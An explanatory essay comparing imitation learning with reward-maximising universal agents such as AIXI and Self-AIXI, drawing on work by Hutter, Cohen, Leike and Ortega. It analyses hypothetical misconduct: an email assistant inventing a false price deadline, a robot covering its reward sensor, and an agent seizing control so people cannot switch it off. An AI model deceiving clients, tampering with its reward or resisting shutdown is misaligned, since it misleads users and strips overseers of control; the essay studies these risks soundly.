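# Imitation learning and goal-driven universal agents: which is the safer design?

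## Two ways to choose an action

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two main ways to train an AI system to act. Imitation learning fits the system to examples of somebody's behaviour; reinforcement learning fits it to a score. Suppose a firm sets up an AI assistant to answer client email, and a client writes that her last delivery came late and that she may not renew her contract. The firm could have built the assistant around the question "what would the employee who looked after this client write?" or around the question "which reply brings in the most revenue?" Much of the time both lead to the same polite email. They come apart in a case like this one, with invented numbers:

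| Possible reply | Chance that the employee would write it | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise and offer a phone call | 70% | €4,000 |
| Apologise and offer a discount | 28% | €4,500 |
| Claim, falsely, that prices go up on Friday | 2% | €6,000 |

An imitator picks its reply with the probabilities in the middle column, so it lies about one time in fifty, as often as the employee does. A goal-driven agent ranks the replies by the right-hand column and sends the false deadline every time. It would do so even if no employee had ever sent one, because it doesn't use the middle column. The firm presumably wanted revenue from honest dealing but wrote down only "revenue". An imitator doesn't need a written goal, but the firm then depends on the employee's character and on the imitator predicting her correctly.

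### Copying a demonstrator

A *history* is everything the assistant has done and observed so far, including the earlier messages in the thread. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The middle column of the table shows one policy's output for one history. The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose behaviour supplies the examples, here the employee.

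Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as approximating a demonstrator's policy from a record of behaviour. They point out that the record usually holds only the action the demonstrator took. The archive shows that the employee offered a phone call in May, but the imitator has to work out from many emails that she had a 28% chance of offering a discount.

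The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the archive as ordinary training data. The trainer adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). In practice this means minimising the average of −ln(probability given to the recorded action). If the employee apologised in eight out of ten similar emails, a policy that apologises with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, and one that apologises with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.93. Cloning therefore trains the imitator to match how often the employee took each action, rather than to always take her most common one.

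The usual measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere. In an exercise from Santana, a robot has an obstacle ahead with probability 0.7 and a clear path with probability 0.3. A model that assigns these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.7·ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.4), which is about 0.022. A model that assigns 0.5 to both has a divergence of about 0.082, nearly four times as large.

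The order of P and Q can matter a lot for safety. Suppose an employee never invents a deadline, and an imitator copies her perfectly except that it invents a deadline in one of every hundred emails. D(employee‖imitator) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, which looks like excellent copying. D(imitator‖employee) is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the employee has zero probability of doing. Behavioural cloning minimises the first divergence, so it penalises an imitator heavily for leaving out something the demonstrator does, but only lightly for adding a rare action she would never take.

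A good score on the archive also doesn't show how the assistant will handle emails unlike those in the archive. It may have learned from ordinary complaints and then receive a letter from a client's lawyer. Researchers call such a difference between the situations a system learns from and those it acts in *distribution shift*. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other embodied systems, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets in use, and an imitator's own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar ones. But systems that learned from human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods tested alongside them could not, and the survey advises engineers to check data coverage and training choices before blaming a failure on imitation itself.

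In *reinforcement learning* the trainer supplies a number, the reward, and the learner adjusts its policy to raise the total reward it expects. This requires no demonstrator, but the reward must capture what the trainer wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that combines elements of both approaches, starts from demonstrations but tries to infer the reward behind them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the question of "why" the expert acts, whereas plain imitation is concerned with "how". Surveys class inverse reinforcement learning as imitation learning, but it usually produces a goal-driven agent, because the last step is to maximise the inferred reward.

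### A learner that considers every computable explanation

Both designs depend on prediction. The imitator predicts the employee, and the goal-driven agent predicts the clients. Theorists pair each design with an ideal Bayesian predictor to study it apart from the weaknesses of any particular software.

A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses and gives each a starting weight, its *prior*. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the employee, each with weight 0.5. Under hypothesis A she apologises in 90% of her replies to complaints, and under hypothesis B in 50%. The learner predicts an apology with the weighted average probability, 0.7. When she apologises in a reply, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of an apology under that hypothesis, getting 0.45 and 0.25, then divides both by their sum so that they add up to one. Hypothesis A now has weight 0.64, and the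 predicted chance of another apology rises to 0.76. The updated weights are the *posterior*. A second apology raises A's weight to 0.76, but one reply without an apology then lowers it to 0.39, because that outcome had only a 10% chance under A.

This works well if one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption called *realizability*. If the employee in fact apologises only to clients with large accounts, both hypotheses are wrong, and more emails won't fix them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed solving this problem by including every computable hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the resulting *universal prior*. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every computable hypothesis starts above zero and each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets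 about one in a million. These are also the chances of writing each program by tossing a coin for every bit.

The starting weight also limits how much the learner can lose by not knowing the truth. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the short proof. The probability that a mixture of hypotheses assigns to the data is at least the probability that any single hypothesis assigns, multiplied by that hypothesis's starting weight. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss exceeds the single hypothesis's by at most −log(weight), on any sequence of any length. With universal weights and logarithms to base 2, this limit is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. If a 5,000-bit program captures the employee's habits exactly, a universal learner reading her email will lose at most 5,000 bits more than somebody who knew those habits from the start, however long it reads. On average,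 that excess equals the sum of the KL divergences between her true probabilities and the learner's predictions, so large errors must become rare. The bound applies to a learner that only observes, and acting introduces further complications.

No computer can run this predictor. Its weighted average has infinitely many terms, and no computable substitute can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits, by an argument Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a computable method could do this, we could run it and at each step write down a next bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence would be computable, since the method is, but the method would never learn to predict it.

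In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) treats AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected total reward under the universal prior, as a gold standard for practical systems. He reports that a scaled-down approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance. Sterkenburg is unconvinced by the gold standard idea because program length depends on the programming language, and for any working prediction method one can choose a language and some finite limits under which that method counts as an approximation of the ideal. Calling a neural network "approximately universal" therefore conveys very little. Every computable approximation also loses the universality that made the ideal attractive.

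Despite this criticism, the ideal still has a more modest use in comparing two designs. If a design goes wrong even when its predictor is as good as a universal one, better prediction alone will not fix it. Success in the ideal case supports a much weaker conclusion, because a guarantee for the ideal learner may not hold for a real one with finite data and a limited range of hypotheses.

### When does a system have a goal?

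Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to tell whether it pursues a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) offers a test based on behaviour. He compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which searches possible continuations for the move that does best against the strongest replies. The other looks up the same moves in a table, so the two are indistinguishable in normal play. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, which takes the rules as an input, still plays perfectly. The table keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone.

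On Shah's account, a system is goal-directed if there is a goal that lets us predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve it. If a new law entitled clients to a refund whenever a seller had misled them, the revenue-driven email assistant would stop inventing deadlines once it learned of the law, because false deadlines would now lose money. An assistant that had only stored the employee's habits would go on inventing them one time in fifty.

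Shah acknowledges that the test is imprecise. Searching over actions does not make a system goal-directed, since a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A. Explicit search is not necessary either, since people pursue goals without having one written into their brains. Shah has no theory of which goals should count, though "follow exactly this policy" must not, or every system would pass. He adds that people may describe a clever system as pursuing a goal only because they have no better model of it. This matters for arguments about risk, such as the forecast that an AI will resist being switched off because it could not then achieve its goal. That forecast is about a new circumstance, so it deserves confidence only if the goal predicts the system's behaviour well.

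The disputed case is an imitator that copies a goal-directed person. The real employee would react to the refund law, so an accurate imitator of her must too, and it is hard to see how it could work out what she would do without something like her own reasoning about her goals. By the test above, that imitator looks goal-directed. Shah at first held that a system is not goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because it is looking at another agent. He later gave up that label in the discussion under the essay, but still thought it important whether the goals an AI pursues belong to other agents.

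There are reasons to keep the two designs distinct. If the employee stops caring about renewals and starts caring about whether her clients are well served, an imitator that keeps learning from her will follow, whereas an agent built to raise revenue will keep raising revenue. (An imitator that had stopped learning from her might also carry on as before.) Extra computing power makes the goal-driven agent better at getting revenue, but it should only make the imitator more like an employee whose own abilities have not changed. An imitator is no safer than what it copies, however. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, describes an ideal agent that acts by continuing the patterns in its experience, and allows that such an agent could learn reward maximisation as one of those patterns.

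### Where language models sit

Large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, mix the two methods. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of mostly human text. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the history, the next token as the action, and everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator. Ortega notes that such models do not inherit the universal learner's guarantee, because their size and training are finite and they only approximate next-token prediction. Given the client's complaint, a model at this stage continues the document as similar documents continue, perhaps with a reply from the firm or a second complaint.

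Developers then train the model further on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they would like. This is still imitation, but of more carefully chosen demonstrators. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and human raters, a second model that predicts their ratings, or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the model's probabilities no longer estimate what any person would write. How far they shift towards high-scoring answers depends on the amount of reward training and on how strictly the developers keep the model close to its earlier probabilities. A present-day assistant therefore lies somewhere between the imitator and the goal-driven agent, and we cannot predict from its training alone how it would do on Shah's test.

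## How a goal-driven universal agent chooses, and what makes it dangerous

AIXI learns from observations and rewards, not from a demonstrator. It predicts where each course of action would lead and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003) proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a formal definition of the AI problem, arguing that most or all of what people call intelligence amounts to maximising some measure of success.

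### The action rule

At each step k the agent outputs an action aₖ and receives a *percept* xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It plans as far ahead as step m, its horizon. AIXI chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) ]

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts x₁ to xₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ.

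The sum at the right-hand end is over programs, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, including what rewards follow. A program stays in the sum only if it reproduces the whole history, so one that predicted a reward of 0.7 yesterday, when the actual reward was 0.8, is permanently excluded. Each remaining program of ℓ bits keeps its universal prior weight of 2^(−ℓ).

These weights multiply the summed reward from now until the horizon, and nothing else about the future enters the formula. So if two plans bring the same reward, AIXI ranks them equally, even if one wrecks something the designers valued but forgot to reward.

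The rest of the line alternates between averaging over the possible percepts (Σ) and choosing the best action after one arrives (max). Suppose a cleaning robot has two steps left, and either the kitchen or the hall is dirty, with equal probability. Cleaning the dirty room gives a reward of 1. The robot could use the first step to read a map that shows where the dirt is. If it had to fix both actions in advance, "read the map, then clean the kitchen" would be worth 0.5. Because the rule lets the second action depend on what the map shows, AIXI assigns reading the map a value of 1. AIXI will therefore give up reward for information whenever it expects to recover that reward later, without a separate instruction to be curious.

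### Tampering with the reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with the process that delivers its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays, with perfect accuracy, how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: reward is the number on the box, or reward is the number the camera sees. They would predict different rewards only if somebody held a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. So the problem remains even if people can measure exactly what they want.

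A cleaning robot that gets its reward from a dirt sensor is in the same position. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 a step and 1,001 steps remain. Covering the sensor would earn 1 a step if reward is the sensor reading, and 0 if reward is real cleanliness. The robot can cover the sensor for one step to find out which is true, then do whatever earns more reward for the remaining 1,000.

| Plan | Total if reward is the sensor reading | Total if reward is real cleanliness |
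|---|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 800.8 | 800.8 |
| Test once, then do what pays | 1,001 | 800 |

If the robot gives the sensor hypothesis a probability of p, the test has an expected total of 1,001p + 800(1 − p), which is 800 + 201p. This is more than 800.8 when p is above 0.8/201, or about 0.4%, so a robot that is 99% sure its reward comes from clean floors will still run the test. Its reward actually comes through the sensor, so it gets a reward of 1 during the test and keeps the sensor covered for the other 1,000 steps.

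The result depends heavily on the horizon. With N steps left, the threshold is 4/(N + 4), which is 80% on the last step, 27% with 11 steps left and 3.8% with 101.

According to Cohen, the danger is what the agent would do to keep the sensor covered. People who noticed would uncover it or switch the agent off, so the agent's surest way to keep receiving reward is to gain enough control that nobody can do either. When the interviewer asks why the agent wouldn't settle for something easier, such as editing its own code, Cohen replies that somebody would shut it down the next day. He adds that a reward maximiser would go to great lengths to raise its chance of uninterrupted reward, even from 99.9999% to 99.99999%.

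The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias against the hypothesis that reward is the sensor reading.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
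6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, here humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Critics have objected most to the idea that a trained agent would try to maximise reward. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming what the system pursues, just as a person can know that heroin would feel wonderful and not want to take it. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out early in each game what earns reward and then pursue it. That seems right for this task, and Cohen thinks many economically valuable tasks resemble it, though he grants that an agent could do some narrow tasks well without reasoning this way. But an agent that can work out what earns points in a game may not pursue reward everywhere else.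 The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but for trained systems only experiments can settle the question.

The assumption about bias depends on the setting, as Cohen acknowledges. The hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" explains all of a chess program's rewards. The rival explanation has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games, so it is much longer. An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the sensor hypothesis adds little to the length of its description.

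Suppose the cleaning robot has only the two hypotheses, and the program for the sensor hypothesis is b bits longer. Under the universal prior, the sensor hypothesis starts with probability 1/(1 + 2^b), and the test is worthwhile once more than 4 · 2^b steps remain. For 20 extra bits that is about 4.2 million steps, or seven weeks at one step a second. For 100 extra bits it is about 5 × 10^30 steps, more than any robot will run. A designer who could build in a bias that large would defeat the argument. One of the interviewers suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some way to tell the agent this, such as a button that marks those rewards as false, and that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses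 the button". This hypothesis is somewhat longer than the original sensor hypothesis, and Cohen would like to see research on whether such additions could make it long enough.

Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, and he thinks it could be safe. He discusses other ways to avoid the danger, including imitation learning and agents that optimise only for the near future, for which a test isn't worthwhile. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposes principles meant to remove the incentive to tamper while keeping the agent goal-driven. So reward tampering is a hazard of maximising an observed reward over a long horizon, and some goal-driven agents may avoid it.

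### Learning about a world that can destroy the agent

A universal predictor has a limit on its total loss. Hutter showed in 2003 that no such limit exists for reward. He describes two worlds in which the agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all its later reward. In one world, 0 leads to maximum reward forever and 1 leads to none, and in the other world the results are reversed. Any agent that doesn't know which world it is in will do as badly as possible in one of them, because it can't undo its first action after learning which world it is in.

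Theorists therefore turned to a weaker standard. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation over time. An agent stuck in a pit meets this standard if it does as well as possible from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this weaker standard is dangerous.

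Their proof first shows that such an agent must try everything, again and again. Suppose that it had jumped off a roof ten times and would never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches its experience exactly so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh jump. In that environment the agent would miss the reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal after all. The same reasoning applies to any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. (One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.)

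If some course of action would destroy the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most 0.99^n, which is under 1% after 500 attempts and goes to zero as n grows. The agent can escape only if it loses the means to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because it has lost most of its power to act. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It concerns the infinite long run and gives no date by which the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated.

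AIXI avoids this outcome because it is not asymptotically optimal. It explores only while it expects exploring to increase its reward, and it can stop too early. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At first, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent explores. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the risky action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 101.

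A goal-driven universal agent therefore either explores until something destroys or disables it, or relies on what it already knows and may stay wrong forever. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring.

### What if the prior is bad?

How soon AIXI stops exploring depends on its prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. In 2003, Hutter expected the choice to matter only slightly for AIXI too. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice can determine everything AIXI does.

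They construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable policy, such as "always turn left", and define an environment they call hell. Hell behaves just as the ordinary universal mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

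While the agent keeps turning left, hell and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no percept can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, hell keeps 99% of the weight indefinitely. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so turning right has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore turn left for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even though only turning right could give it evidence to correct the prior.

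Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy, whether wise, foolish or malicious, there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly the same reward as that policy in every environment. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike later adapted the theorem to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

Nobody has a definition of a "sensible" programming language that would rule out those that make hell so easy to describe, although this prior would not be chosen by accident. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration would reduce the problem, since an agent that sometimes turned right would discover that hell is not there. But exploring enough to overcome every bad prior would bring back the danger of trying everything.

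The theorem also makes it harder to compare the two designs by watching how they behave. If the favoured policy is that of a careful employee, a dogmatic AIXI will act just like her, but only because it expects punishment for doing anything else. It will stop acting like her once it expects almost no reward from working her way.

### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI recomputes its whole future plan at every step. Practical systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, save computation by training a policy to predict the moves a search would find. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) built an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, around this idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

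Self-AIXI has two Bayesian mixtures. One predicts the environment, as in AIXI. The other, a mixture of policies, predicts the agent's own next action from its past actions, as an imitator would predict a demonstrator's. For each available action, the agent estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. The mixture of policies then learns from that action, so its next prediction is of a slightly better agent.

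Suppose a cleaning robot has cleaned on half its days and idled on the rest, and it earns a reward of 0.8 for cleaning and nothing for idling. Based on that record, it expects an average reward of 0.4 tomorrow, whatever it does today. Over the two days, cleaning today is therefore worth 1.2 and idling today is worth 0.4, so it cleans. It then raises its estimate of how likely it is to clean tomorrow.

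Catt and colleagues proved that the expected performance gap between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. It also requires a condition on how the agent values actions outside its usual behavior. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. In small experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

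Self-AIXI differs little from an imitator. Both make predictions, and both may predict actions, but only Self-AIXI ranks actions by their consequences. If it drew its next action at random from its predictions of its own actions, it would imitate its own past, and a robot that had idled half the time would keep idling half the time. Taking the highest-ranked action instead turns the same predictions into a goal-driven agent that approaches AIXI.

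Self-prediction can delay a hazard, though. Suppose the robot with 1,001 steps left predicts that it will go back to cleaning whatever the result of the sensor test. The test is then worth only a single step's reward, so the robot needs 80% credence in the sensor hypothesis, instead of 0.4%, before the test is worth running. This protection disappears once the robot predicts that it would act on the result.

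### Does AIXI describe trained systems?

People disagree about whether any of this applies to real AI. AIXI carries out an infinite calculation, which trained systems don't, and it also uses reward differently. AIXI receives reward throughout its life and plans to get more of it. Developers of language models use reward during training to bring out the behaviour they want, usually over short episodes, and the finished model may never receive a reward again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reinforcement learning of today's language-model agents as retrospective, because it strengthens what worked in the past and does not use the model's predictions to plan. On that description, such training does not perform the sensor calculation, though a system might still learn to perform it.

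AIXI also stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats AIXI as a good model of such an agent and contrasts it with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A robot, for example, is part of its world. Its computer can be unplugged, and people and other machines can form expectations of what it will do.

Defenders reply that AIXI is a model of where AI is heading. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it as the theoretical upper limit of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach. The group includes Hutter and consists mostly of Google DeepMind researchers. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already taken in the same training data.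 A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but they say AIXI must eventually win as the range of tasks broadens. They also admit a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice.

This reply supports using AIXI to ask what would happen if reward maximisation succeeded completely, but it gives much less reason to expect that current training leads there. The limit is also less definite than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues measure intelligence by average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter had already shown that this score depends so heavily on the choice of programming language that AIXI can score close to the bottom.

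Other theorists have changed the model to answer the criticism. Meulemans and colleagues extend AIXI and Self-AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. They suggest these agents as a model for systems built on large pretrained models, which also predict both their own actions and what they will observe. The change can reverse an agent's decision when it and an identical copy each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other. Betrayal brings a higher reward whatever the other does, so an agent of the older kind betrays. An agent of the new kind cooperates, because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and mutual cooperation brings a higher reward than mutual betrayal. If changing how an agent models itself can alter its behaviour this much, each hazard derived for AIXI needs checking again in a model closer to the systems people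 build.

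## How a universal agent can act by continuing patterns

In March 2026, Pedro Ortega of Daios Technologies described a universal agent that predicts what comes next in the record of everything written so far and, when its turn comes, writes what it predicts. Unlike AIXI, it never ranks its actions. Its definition contains no reward. It treats any rewards among its observations like other data and may ignore them.

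### One program for the whole correspondence

The agent's outputs and its inputs from the world alternate in a single stream of symbols. For an email assistant, the stream is all of the firm's correspondence, including the clients' complaints, the employee's replies and the assistant's own. Anything the assistant doesn't write counts as input from the world, so the employee is part of the world.

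Each hypothesis is a program that generates the entire stream, actions and observations together. AIXI's programs only need to predict how the world responds to an action, because a separate rule picks the action. Here each program also gives a probability to every action the agent might take. A program of ℓ bits starts with the universal prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the agent then repeats four steps:

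1. It draws one program at random, with a probability equal to the program's current weight.
2. It takes an action, using the probabilities that this program gives.
3. The world responds, for instance with a client's answer.
4. It multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to this response, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

If νₚ(o | h, a) is the probability that program p gives to response o after history h and action a, then step 4 is

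new weight of p = (old weight of p) · νₚ(o | h, a) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same product over all programs. Researchers call the first two steps *Thompson sampling*. Averaged over the random draw, the chance of each action is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities for it, so the agent is an imitator of whatever generates the stream.

A long planning horizon made it worthwhile for the cleaning robot to cover its dirt sensor, but Ortega's agent has no planning horizon. A robot built this way covers its sensor only as often as the programs it still finds plausible would. If it has watched a cleaner who never does this, it should almost never do it either, provided that watching the cleaner constrains what the robot does, and most of the difficulty lies in that condition.

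### Finding the rule behind the examples

According to Ortega, imitating a pattern means finding a short program that generates it. Ortega calls the reusable rule inside such a program a *schema*.

Suppose the employee has answered twenty complaints about late parcels, some with a refund and the rest with an apology. A 40-bit program contains the rule "refund if the parcel is more than five days late". A 60-bit program stores the twenty answers as a list and guesses after that. Both predict all twenty replies correctly, but the program with the rule has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. If the assistant then replies to a twenty-first client, whose parcel is nine days late, it will almost certainly offer a refund, though it has never dealt with this client and may never have seen a nine-day delay.

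The agent acts by analogy in the sense that it treats the new case like the old ones, because the shortest program that generates the old answers also generates an answer to the new case. Written instructions can also help. If the stream includes the firm's handbook, and the handbook sets out the refund rule, a program can be shorter because it can look the rule up instead of containing it.

Often more than one analogy fits. If none of the twenty parcels was six or seven days late, "more than five days" and "more than a week" explain the replies equally well. If the programs for the two rules are equally long, the assistant refunds a six-day delay half the time until the employee answers such a complaint herself, which rules out one of the programs.

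### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The programs assigned probabilities to both the agent's action and the world's response. An ordinary Bayesian learner would use both, but step 4 uses only the response.

To see why, take two programs with a weight of 0.5 each. They make identical predictions about how clients respond. Program A gives a probability of 0.9 to offering a phone call, and program B gives it 0.1. The assistant's overall chance of offering a call is therefore 0.5. Suppose it happens to offer one. If it counts its own reply as evidence, A's weight becomes

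(0.5 · 0.9) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9.

The chance of another phone call rises to 0.82, and a second call would bring A's weight to 0.988. The assistant has learned nothing about its clients or the employee, but its random first choice has made it more likely to choose the same way again. If the first reply had offered something else, the assistant would have become just as confident in B. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay at 0.5 however many replies the assistant sends, until it receives an observation that the two programs predicted differently.

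*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error self-delusion and traces it to facts available to the demonstrator but not to the imitator. In the paper's simplest example, one box holds a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model of these games correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert opens a box, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it did the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opened, when the true chance is one half.

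Statisticians call the prize's location a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. They write P(prize | a) for the chance of a prize after seeing somebody take action a, and P(prize | do(a)) for the chance after intervening by taking a oneself. Here P(prize | a) is 1 and P(prize | do(a)) is 1/2. An agent trained on other people's behaviour learns P(prize | a), but it needs P(prize | do(a)) to choose its own actions.

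Self-delusion can override bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that starts with no idea which arm is best might pull arm 3 and win nothing. The failure should cut the odds of arm 3 against each other arm to a third, because a bad arm is three times as likely to fail. But an imitator that counts its own pull as evidence of which arm is best also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, and the imitator's confidence in arm 3 rises from 20% to 33% after a loss, when it should have fallen to 8%.

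An imitator of this kind settled on a wrong arm in two of the three published runs. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's output becomes part of the text it is continuing, so the model can treat its own guess as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model continues as if such a person had written the name and generates sentences defending it.

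To test this, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on games with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten of the settings were the same in every game and five changed at random. The experts who produced the training games always knew the full code, so the model learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last five switches. When the model played for itself, it had to guess those five, but it still predicted that the lock would open. The KL divergence between its predictions about the lock and the truth was 1.39. After further training on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, this fell to 0.18. The share of games it solved hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because the training corrected its predictions about the lock but gave it no way to work out the five random settings.

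Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more expert games would not have helped, because even a perfect predictor of the experts would have the same false belief. Training the model on its own output did help, but Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two findings are consistent because the padlock games recorded whether the lock had opened, while text that a model has merely published includes no such correction.

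Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the learner takes its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been. The trainer adjusts the learner towards that answer. Because the learner's memory now contains its own guesses, it learns that they are not evidence about the hidden facts. This method needs a live expert. A recorded demonstration becomes useless once the learner departs from it, because it doesn't show what the expert would have done next.

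Sometimes no remedy is needed. If a client's email contains everything the employee knew when she replied, her reply reveals no hidden facts, and counting the assistant's own replies as evidence does little harm. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on simple games, so we can't tell from their results how much of what large language models make up comes from self-delusion.

Douglas and colleagues also found a related problem in models that developers steer by having them predict the next step in a record that ends in success. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model trained on random players learns that two thirds of the winners started with a heart. It therefore usually starts with a heart too, choosing its first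 card as if a random player would choose the rest. But if it started with a diamond, it would reliably pick diamonds in the next two rounds and win.

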